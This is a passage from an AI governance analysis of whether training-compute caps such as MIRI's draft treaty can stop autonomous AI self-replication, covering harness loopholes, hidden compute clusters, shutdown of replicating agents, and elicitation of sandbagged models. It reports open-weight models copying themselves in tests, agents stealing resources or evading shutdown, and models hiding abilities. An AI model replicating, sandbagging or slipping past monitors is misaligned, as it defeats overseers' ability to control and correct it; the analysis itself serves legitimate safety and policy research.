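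Copies of an agent would also compete with one another, since they would sell the same services to the same clients. If a market spends $72,000 a day on work these agents can do, and each copy costs $48 a day, the market can support at most 1,500 copies. An agent could steal money or computing power instead of earning it, but its victims would have a strong reason to find it and shut it down.

Shutdown is the barrier that people control most directly. An agent that rents a closed model depends on both the model's developer and its own hosting company. Anthropic, for example, by default keeps data from Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't depend on the developer, but it still depends on a hosting company unless it runs on machines that nobody is watching. Defenders could shrink the population without finding every copy. In the example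 with a 12% success rate, they would have to remove more than 10% of the copies each day, or more than 15% if a better harness raised the success rate to 14%.

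## Does a training-compute cap reach what happens after training?

A training-compute cap covers later changes to a model only if they involve more training. MIRI's draft treaty bans large further training runs and puts medium-sized ones under inspection, but it places few limits on harnesses or inference compute. It also lets people keep using every model that exists when it takes effect, including the open-weight models that have copied themselves in tests. How much this weakens the cap depends on how much more those models can do with better harnesses.

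### What the MIRI draft limits

The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. Runs below those limits but above 10^22 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who review the code and data and allow only methods on an approved list. Developers don't have to report smaller runs.

The draft's definition of a training run covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training a model against copies of itself. Any further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training and is subject to the 10^23 limit.

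Existing models stay legal under the draft. Scher and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train. Developers have published the weights of many of these models. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using those weights but feasible to stop large modifications. Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself in a third of the runs it didn't refuse, probably took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Nobody could train such a model again under the draft, but anyone who had downloaded it could keep running it in any harness.

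The draft's wording may allow more post-training than its 10^23 FLOP limit suggests. The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each be below the limit, though the inspectors could refuse to approve the later ones. A series of runs just below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

The boundary between pre-training and post-training is also unclear. The draft's definitions count the reinforcement learning that follows a new model's pre-training as post-training, which would limit it to 10^23 FLOP. But Scher and colleagues say they meant this limit for models older than the agreement, and their definition of pre-training includes reinforcement learning before any specialisation. Some developers now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so a new model could get several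 times more reinforcement learning under the second reading than under the first.

### Whether any article covers harnesses

The draft's exclusion of prompting from the "methods used to create frontier models" has little effect, even though it looks like an exemption for harness work, because no later article uses the term. The article that matters is Article VIII, on restricted research.

Article VIII restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists better training methods, decentralised training, chip manufacturing and chip design, but not harnesses, tools or ways of using inference compute. However, Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the ban would need to cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in inference algorithms.

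The treaty could close this gap without a formal amendment. The list is open-ended, and the agreement's technical body can redefine restricted research unless the United States or China vetoes the change. In an emergency, the head of that body can change the definition immediately for thirty days. But Article VIII also protects research on specific applications, which would probably cover many commercial harnesses.

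Article XIII lets the technical body test models, and Scher and colleagues want it to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But the article covers only models that come out of declared training. It doesn't cover an old model that nobody has trained further, or one fine-tuned with less than 10^22 FLOP. The body could presumably download an open-weight model and test it anyway, but it couldn't do this with a closed one.

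The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a much weaker agent copied itself from server to server, the copying would not put anyone in breach of the training limits.

| Change to an agent | Does it use training FLOP? | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| New harness, tools or saved notes | No | Allowed, unless the technical body widens the research ban |
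| More inference compute per task | No | Allowed |
| Further training below 10^22 FLOP | Yes | Allowed without a report |
| Further training from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training above 10^23 FLOP | Yes | Banned |

### What inspectors could see

The draft requires owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. A group with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 7 days and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, but would need at least 730 days to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which gives the same result as 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, and they call this realistic but optimistic. Reinforcement learning would probably take several times longer.

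These times hold only if inspectors find every larger cluster. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, and evidence reviewed by Koopmanschap and Barten suggests that much larger ones could escape notice. They describe a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every facility in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. On the draft's assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would take about 12 days to reach 10^23 FLOP and four months to reach 10^24.

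Harness work needs far less compute. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per active weight for each token. In Lewis's experiment on software repairs, a model with 3 billion active weights read about 81 million tokens while using the improved harness. That took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, or one part in 20,000 of the lowest threshold in the draft, and none of it counts as training.

Heavy inference could also stay below the monitoring threshold. A model with 4.6 billion active weights is about the largest that would fit under the cap if trained on as much text as recent Qwen models. It needs around 10^15 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens. Using a thousand times more compute on the same task would take 16 H100s about a minute at full speed, or about 20 minutes at 5% of full speed. Reading tool results and earlier text would add to the compute needed, but not enough to require a large cluster.

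Harness experiments would look like permitted work even inside a monitored facility, because inspectors there need to tell training from inference, and testing a harness is inference. One method in the draft is to slow the connections between chips, which hinders training much more than inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing something dangerous.

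The methods for detecting training also have weaknesses. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centres, but that nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Start-ups have pre-trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, so slow links are a weaker barrier. Counters built into the chips would give better evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

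### The argument that the cap leaks

The case against relying on a cap to prevent replication has three premises:

1. Whether an agent can replicate depends on its harness as well as its model.
2. A limit on training FLOP does not count improvements to the harness.
3. Those improvements are large enough to turn some permitted model from one that can't replicate into one that can.

If all three premises are true, someone could build a replicating agent without breaking the cap. The hand-over failures in Palisade's replication tests and the apparent gains from inherited notes in Anthropic's support the first premise. The second follows from how every proposed cap defines training compute. Defenders of a cap can still reply that a treaty may limit post-training and harness research by other means, and that the weights restrict what any harness can achieve.

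### Limits on post-training

A post-training limit blocks the largest further gains, such as Cursor's, from old models. It also gives inspectors something to look for, because a run large enough to produce them keeps a small cluster busy for months.

The post-training limit works best against broad improvements in ability. It does much less about narrow training that takes little compute and might help a replicating agent, such as teaching a model to use tools. Removing a model's tendency to refuse would also probably fall far below the reporting threshold. The limit has no effect on agents whose weights stay the same.

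### Limits on research

A ban on harness research would address the problem more directly, but it would be hard to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect to verify their research restrictions partly by interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. This is plausible for the roughly 5,000 technical staff they count at the leading AI companies. But they estimate that several million to tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and many of them could work on a harness. AI models can do it too, sometimes cheaply, as they did in Evo-Bench.

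A compute cap by itself wouldn't slow research on harnesses. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how many past algorithmic improvements researchers could have discovered under various limits on FLOP or hardware, and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Those improvements mostly concerned how to build and train models. Harness experiments don't require training a model, so a cap should slow them even less.

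Legal restrictions could still have some effect. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law, and suggest restricting publication and funding first. The draft forbids parties to publish, host, teach or fund banned research. Applying this ban to harnesses would interrupt the open-source releases that let anyone with an old model benefit from other people's work. It would also outlaw much of the ordinary development of coding assistants and office software, which governments would be reluctant to do. Small groups working in private would be the hardest to stop.

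### The weights as a ceiling

The best reply to the leak argument is that a harness can only bring out abilities the weights make possible. In Palisade's tests, newer versions of Claude Opus did far better than older ones in the same harness. Many failures on long tasks also persist no matter how many times an agent retries.

In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, consider this objection to their own argument. They use "non-model gains" to mean improvements that don't come from a better base model, including more inference compute, better systems built around the model, and access to restricted assets such as classified data. They accept that most of the striking results came from models at or near the frontier, such as Google's Big Sleep, an agent that found a previously unknown software flaw. But they answer that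 non-model gains raise what people can do with cheaper and more widely available models, so more people can reach a dangerous level even if the best achievable result doesn't change. This matters for replication because anyone who obtained one working agent could copy it.

Goemans and colleagues also cite a small model that would probably have fit under a 10^24 FLOP cap. Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion weights, matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many of its own answers. If it was pre-trained on the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba reported for the Qwen3 models, that would have taken about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. However, they cite it as an example of using more inference compute and don't suggest that it equalled o3-mini as an agent.

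The ceiling on what a model can do with scaffolding and fine-tuning would protect against autonomous replication only if it were low enough, and nobody knows where it is for any given model. The ceiling that matters is that of the best model people can still legally use. Under the MIRI draft, legal models would include every open-weight model released before the agreement, many of them trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. A training-compute cap would slow the arrival of models with higher ceilings, but it would not lower the ceiling of the best model already available.

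### Whether the gains are large enough

Qwen3.6-35B, which may have fit under the cap, has already copied a model onto an easy target in a few attempts, so models under the cap may not need a better harness to do this. Better handling of the steps after the break-in could plausibly raise Qwen3.6-35B's success rate.

There is only weak evidence that a better harness would also let such a model acquire resources and keep its copies running, because a harness probably helps least where mistakes are hard to notice or undo.

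The leak argument therefore refutes the claim that a cap by itself limits what agents can do. It doesn't yet show that a capped model could become a self-sustaining replicator, because nobody has measured how much of the whole task such a model could complete with a much better harness.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Most researchers who criticise compute thresholds would keep them for a narrower purpose, such as the initial filter Heim and Koessler favour. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) takes a similar view and notes that the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and the British code of practice impose no duties on inference. Ansari also summarises Sara Hooker's harsher criticism that compute thresholds are shortsighted because they ignore what users can gain at inference and assume a stable relationship between training compute and ability.

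Pistillo and Villalobos, as Ansari reports, identified four ways to get a more capable model without crossing a training threshold:

- fine-tuning an existing model with less compute than the threshold;
- transferring abilities from a larger model, for example by distillation;
- enlarging a model after its initial training;
- using much more inference compute than usual.

The first three involve training, so a treaty can limit them by counting FLOP more carefully. Only the last needs no further training. Ansari gives an illustrative example of an ability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training but might need only 10^24 with enough inference. This agrees with the rule of thumb derived from Ord's figures.

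When a compute threshold is only a filter for deciding which models to test, regulators can test a model again if someone finds a better harness. With a cap, the threshold is the main protection, so regulators have to be right in advance about every model below it. The MIRI draft has some features of both, since its technical body can test newly trained models and lower the thresholds. However, lowering a threshold would not withdraw models that people already have.

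Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, concede much of this. They list innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement, partly because these could arrive with little warning. They also acknowledge early signs that AI development may come to depend less on large training runs. In November 2025 they judged that the agreement would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that delay could change this. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft also states that large training runs are not the only source of rapid gains, and gives this as the reason for restricting research.

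Scher and colleagues also write that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments that waited too long will have to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. They mainly had superintelligence and automated AI research in mind. Anyone who considers a self-sustaining replicator dangerous enough would have to apply the same reasoning to the models that exist when an agreement takes effect.

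### How other proposals differ

Proposed caps vary a thousandfold, and a few proposals also limit how fast a computing cluster may run. The table draws mainly on the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Regulates training above | Limit on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | None |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
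| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second, licence above 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP per second, licence above 10^18 |

The oldest of these, Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is the strictest on existing models. It would ban possessing and using models above the threshold as well as developing them. Members would review the threshold at least once a year and expect to lower it, and the treaty lists new prompting techniques as one reason. Lowering it would make some existing models illegal, so members could respond to a better harness by banning the models that benefited from it. But governments would then have to remove copies of open weights from private computers, which Scher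 and colleagues consider infeasible.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, counts training compute more broadly. A fine-tuned model's total includes the original training, the fine-tuning and the computation that prepared the data. A distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model that supplied the examples. Orca took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, but would count as more than 2 × 10^25 under this rule because it learned partly from GPT-4's answers. The rule closes the loophole of successive small runs, but inspectors would need to know a model's whole history, and adding a new harness still wouldn't change the total.

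Aguirre also proposes limiting inference to 10^20 FLOP per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. This would constrain a company running an enormous system but not a replicating agent. A thousand copies of an agent, each using a whole Nvidia A100 chip, would together run at about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 1/300 of the limit. Regulators wouldn't necessarily even add the copies together, because the limit applies to each cluster separately.

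*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti and others, comes closest to regulating changes after training. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require a licence for modifications that make a model more capable, regardless of how much compute they use. If "modification" included harnesses, regulators could act on a dangerous harness without showing that anyone had trained anything. They would also have to decide which of the many routine updates to agent software add capability, and test those that might.

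### Governing inference and harnesses directly

The alternative is to control how people run models. Ansari rated twenty ways of doing so, such as identity checks on customers, limits on what an agent may do, records of its tool use, and a switch that suspends a running system. Fifteen already have some commercial version in use. Ansari based the ratings largely on companies' documentation, and a second person checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. The ratings show that the basic technology exists, but not that it would withstand a determined opponent.

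None of the twenty controls was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into the model, and the companies' controls don't cover open-weight models on private machines. An agent that rented access to a closed model would face most of the controls, while one with its own copy of an open-weight model would avoid the model developer's controls but might still have to pass the hosting company's identity checks.

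Cloud companies are a natural place to look for replicating agents, since an agent without its own hardware has to rent or steal some. Goemans and colleagues discuss identity checks, automated searches for signs of misuse, and monitoring for unusual surges in inference compute, but warn of serious legal, commercial and privacy obstacles. Surges would be a poor sign of replication because each copy may need only one chip. Many new accounts doing the same kind of work would be a better sign, but spotting them might require rival companies to share data.

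They also propose duties for companies whose systems perform much better than the underlying model. A company selling a powerful coding agent would test it for dangerous abilities, much as developers now test models. This would cover major commercial harnesses but not privately written ones. Another suggestion is to estimate what people with given resources could get out of a model within a given time, rather than its absolute limit. That would suit a treaty better than a single test in a standard harness, because regulators could repeat the estimate as tools improve.

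The MIRI draft's rules on chips may do more against replication than its limit on training. Most AI chips would sit in monitored facilities, whose operators might have to declare what the chips were running. Inspectors could rerun declared work to check the declarations, and would switch off hardware they couldn't verify. A copy that had broken into such a facility would be an undeclared program, and inspectors might notice it. Scher and colleagues designed these checks to detect prohibited training, so the technical body would have to extend them to undeclared inference. The checks wouldn't cover small clusters, consumer devices, or machines in countries that hadn't joined.

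## How large a margin would a cap need, and how could it be tested?

A cap meant to prevent autonomous replication has to lie below the training compute at which replication first appears, because people will keep improving the models it permits. Depending on the assumptions, the gap could be from about tenfold to more than ten thousandfold. Testers can narrow that range by measuring how much more capability they can get from existing models. These tests can show that a margin is too small, but not that it is large enough.

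### An illustrative calculation

Suppose replication first appears in a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. Suppose also that better harnesses, fine-tuning and extra inference compute will together bring a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and that training efficiency will rise threefold a year for two years. Two years is the upper end of MIRI's guess at how long its own agreement would take to come into force. The cap would then have to be

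10^25 / (10 × 3 × 3) = 10^25 / 90, or about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

After two years of better training methods, a run of 10^23 FLOP would match a run of 10^24 FLOP today. Later work on the harness and weights would raise the model to the level of one trained with 10^25 FLOP. A run of 10^23 FLOP is about a tenth of the limit in the MIRI draft and about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs, all of which are assumptions. The table holds the starting point at 10^25 FLOP and the period at two years.

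| Gain after training | Yearly rise in efficiency | Total margin | Cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 3 times | 9 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 | 2 times | 40 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 3 times | 90 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 10 | 6 times | 360 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 100 | 3 times | 900 | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 10 times | 1,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 60 times | 36,000 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

### The starting point

Nobody has measured how success at replication varies with training FLOP, and among the models that Air and colleagues tested, success doesn't rise smoothly with rough FLOP estimates. Qwen3.6-27B did better than GPT-5, which very probably took more compute to train, and two Qwen models of the same size and similar estimated compute scored 0% and 13%. The compute level at which replication first appears also depends on how many times each model is tested, because no successes in 25 runs is still compatible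 with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

Scaling laws use pre-training compute to predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text. MIRI points out that nobody can reliably convert that measure into real-world abilities, and that the laws assume fixed algorithms and data. A direct test would be to train a series of models that differ only in compute, then give each the same replication tasks and elicitation effort. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so a government could afford a series of runs up to that size.

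The starting point also depends on which ability counts as replication. Qwen3.6-35B has already broken into an easy target and copied itself there, and its pre-training probably took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by 90 gives a cap of about 7 × 10^21, which 16 H100s could reach in about five days under the MIRI draft's assumptions. Inspectors couldn't enforce such a cap. If replication means the whole sequence, including earning money and surviving attempts at shutdown, no model has demonstrated it, and the starting point is unknown. The example's 10^25 is a guess for an ability somewhere between these two.

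### The two multipliers

A single factor of 10 doesn't reflect how much gains differ between tasks. Epoch AI's estimates for reasoning models ranged from 1 to 100 across benchmarks, and gains are probably largest where a program can check the result. A factor of 10 may therefore be too low for copying and too high for the full replication sequence, which fails if any necessary part fails.

In a preliminary forecast for SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk assessment, Eli and Joel concluded that existing data were insufficient to project how much a model's capabilities would improve after training. They wanted experiments that test how well different improvements combine and that measure gains on tasks relevant to dangerous abilities, rather than an average over ordinary benchmarks.

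The yearly rate of algorithmic improvement is also uncertain. Bengio and colleagues put the gain from better algorithms at two to six times a year and report that experts disagree about how long it can last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score in image recognition halves every nine months, or falls about 2.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval for the yearly fall is about 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

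The same paper gives a reason to think the rate might be lower under a cap. In one accounting it reports, a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 combined about 2,700-fold from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training with only about 2.6-fold, or roughly 9% a year, from changes that help at any scale. If future improvements also help mainly in larger runs, efficiency would grow more slowly under a cap. But GPT-3 took only 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, so many past gains probably already apply to models under a cap of 10^24.

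Multiplying the two factors may count some improvements twice. Researchers often estimate efficiency by comparing finished models, and part of a newer model's score may come from better reinforcement learning or distillation, which the gain after training also includes. If the factors overlapped completely, only the larger would apply, and the example's cap would rise from about 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. The product could also be too small. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better pre-trained models improved faster under reinforcement learning, so progress in pre-training might increase the gain after training.

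### Estimating what more work would achieve

The gain after training is the input that testers can do most to pin down. Guidelines from METR (2024) aim to estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without requiring the testers to do all of that work. The testers start with basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and with the best harness available. They then run the agent on practice tasks and sort its failures by how easily someone could fix them:

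- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that works everywhere. The model refuses, for example, or a bug cuts off its instructions. The testers repair the fault and rerun the task, or simply count the run as a success.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. The testers try to reduce them on the practice tasks but let any that remain in the final test stand.
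- *Trade-offs* have an easy fix for one task that might do harm on another, such as how much detail a summary keeps. The testers can patch these in the final test, or make a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks and then let the rest stand.

A model may refuse on every retry yet stop refusing after a little fine-tuning, so repeated failure is a poor guide to whether someone could fix the problem. The hand-over failures in Palisade's tests show how much it can matter whether a failure is classed as fixable. METR lists delegation that obscures important information among its trade-offs, so a tester who patched the hand-over might have reported a success rate closer to 48% than 19% for Qwen3.5-122B.

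The testers finally declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to beat the score and by comparing the forecast with what agents later achieve. It calls the guidelines informed guesses because it had not tested whether the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

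The token budget also needs testing. METR calls it a spurious failure when an agent gives up with most of its budget unused, but an agent that uses its whole budget may need more tokens. Running the same tasks at one, ten and a hundred times the budget would show whether the score is still rising. Ord's rough trend for reasoning models suggests that a model scoring 20% might score 50% with ten times the inference.

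If several teams build harnesses, the highest score matters most, because a replicator needs only one good harness. Separate teams are less likely to get stuck on the same idea. Yang and colleagues found that independent searches worked better than one long search. But the best of several scores is partly luck, so the organisers should rerun the winning harness on tasks that no team has seen.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and a record of which methods worked and which failed. AISI also matches the elicitation effort to the skills, knowledge and computing power of the people who might misuse the model. A cap has to allow for the most capable of them, because a single working replicator could make copies of itself for everyone else.

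### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

None of these methods measures how much a tester has missed. For that, researchers make a model whose full ability they know. They train it to do badly unless the input contains a password, then ask testers without the password to recover the lost performance. The share recovered is

(score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password).

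If a model scores 70% with the password and 20% without it, and testers raise the score without the password to 60%, they have recovered four-fifths of the hidden ability. The remaining ten points are the elicitation gap, whose size nobody could know for an ordinary model.

In the first such study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden capabilities, even when the demonstrations covered only a narrow subject. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

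In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team tried to identify them. After 160 person-hours without training the models, the second team had classified one of the five correctly. After another 80 hours, with training allowed, it classified two correctly. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the same test restored the full performance of every model that hid abilities, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, which made detection harder.

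The kind of training mattered a great deal. Taylor and colleagues found that neither training on demonstrations from other tests nor training the model not to refuse recovered the hidden performance, and prompting was unreliable. This is a problem for testing replication, because the game used benchmark questions with clear answers, whereas a demonstration of replication would be a long run with many steps. Testers would need good examples for each part they wanted to measure.

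*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to recover abilities from models trained to resist it, but fine-tuning on example runs quickly recovered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that a simple method requiring neither demonstrations nor training recovered only part of the ability.

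These results may overstate how well the methods work. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that password-locked models are easy to unlock, so success on them may be due more to a weak lock than to a strong method. Its own test models are more resistant to both prompting and further training. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that a model that hid its abilities for its own reasons might be harder to unlock.

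Password-locking experiments are also of limited use for setting a cap, because a locked model already has the whole ability in its weights, whereas a better harness or a set of inherited notes can supply information the weights never held. Testers who recovered all of the locked ability could reasonably trust their estimate of what a model can do now, but they still would not know whether the later gain was 2 or 100.

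### How companies allow for later gains

AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem, because a model they test before release may improve afterwards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI says it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the best harnesses available, and fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. Releasing weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features can trigger a new assessment. But a fine-tuned or distilled version of a model that passed ordinarily needs no extra safeguards unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant jump in ability.

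Anthropic's first policy included an explicit buffer, equivalent to sixfold scaling, meant to keep a tested model clear of the dangerous level. In its record of the policy's revisions, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods couldn't make such predictions confidently. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several attempts. A ninetyfold margin would require a forecast across a gap fifteen times as large.

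Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since replaced, required the company to reassess a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic tracked those improvements by calendar time because it had no measure of how much they added. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead commits Anthropic to a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models. That schedule could catch gains from a new harness, but it covers only Anthropic's models, whose weights are private.

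Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken partly from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds need safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly, and that better harnesses can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model hasn't changed. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's practice could be better or worse.

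### Why companies stopped using replication as a trigger

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now holds back a release simply because a model can replicate itself. Anthropic said in 2024 that it had adopted its replication threshold partly as a placeholder while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that replication at the levels it first considered did not require its next tier of safeguards. The four thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 policy cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

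OpenAI tracks an ability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what earlier tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI judged that its account of how autonomous replication would cause such harm was not mature enough, and moved replication to a list of research subjects. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is "doomed", especially for autonomous replication.

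Both companies have a point if the concern is whether copying does great harm by itself. The case for a trigger is stronger in a treaty, because its drafters have to consider whether anyone could undo the copying. Palisade's tests have also made the copying step easier to measure than it was when either company changed its policy.

Some related abilities can still trigger safeguards. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold would cover an agent that can attack well-defended systems from start to finish, but not one that rents servers legitimately. The company used the same framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the highest level of cyber ability in its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists loss of control, including a model evading its developer's control,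 among the systemic risks it assesses.

### Four ways to keep a margin

A treaty could try to preserve its margin in several ways, which differ mainly in cost. None would remove model weights that people have already downloaded.

| Measure | Main cost | Effect on weights already public |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed low cap | Useful models that would have been safe | None |
| Cap lowered on a schedule | Growing limits on ordinary research | None, unless the treaty also bans possession |
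| Retesting old models with new harnesses | Repeated work by skilled testers | Warning only |
| Limits on releasing weights | Less open research, and more control for the companies that hold the weights | None |

MIRI defends a fixed low cap by comparing AI development to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP is below its estimates of the training compute of two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A low cap is harder to enforce because smaller runs need fewer chips. MIRI's example of a run at its limit uses 1,000 chips, compared with 100,000 for a run of 10^26.

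A fixed cap also loses its margin as training becomes more efficient. MIRI proposes keeping any algorithm developed after the agreement off the inspectors' approved list. If that worked, training efficiency would stop improving for monitored runs, and the margin would have to cover only the gains made before the agreement took effect. New methods could still spread among runs below 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would monitor.

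Lowering the cap on a schedule would offset rising efficiency, but the cap would soon approach a practical lower limit. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 in about four years if it fell threefold a year, two years if it fell tenfold, and just over one if it fell 60-fold. MIRI chose 10^22 as the start of monitoring partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, that controlling computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A schedule also sets the rate of reduction in advance, when nobody knows what rate will be needed, so a treaty might do better to tie each reduction to test results.

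Retesting could supply those results, and it is the only one of the four that would measure later gains directly. The computing cost looks manageable. If retesting each model cost about $22,000, the price of the Darwin Gödel Machine's search, a round covering the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted above 10^24 FLOP would cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million, excluding testers' pay. The list would also need to include smaller models, since Qwen3.6-35B may fall below 10^24 FLOP.

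Testers would need better harnesses than the public has, because a test that uses only published harnesses would find a problem after other people could exploit it. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments may work as forecasts, in which a model's performance under heavy elicitation today indicates what later models will do. Such experiments might also predict what an old model will do with future harnesses, though nobody has checked how far ahead these forecasts are reliable. If a retest found that an open-weight model could replicate autonomously, the treaty body could do little more than lower the cap for new models and warn hosting companies.

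Limits on releasing a model's weights would have to take effect before the weights are public. They reduce the margin the model needs, because outsiders can't fine-tune weights they don't have, and the developer can withdraw access if someone builds a dangerous harness. A treaty could therefore allow more training compute for models whose weights stay private. That protection isn't permanent. Barnett points out that the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, that training creates many copies, and that nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted them all. If a developer shared weights with only a small group, authorities might stop the weights spreading further, but they would struggle to prove they had succeeded.

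If a dangerous model is already public, Barnett, like Scher and colleagues, would fall back on controlling inference, although a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on a few. Ansari adds that monitoring for unusually heavy computation will become less effective, since a given level of performance needs less computation each year. Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts against a replicating AI, such as shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and he thinks even these might fail. He notes that some replicating systems could spread widely without being able to do large-scale harm, so the case for such measures would depend on what else the copies could do.
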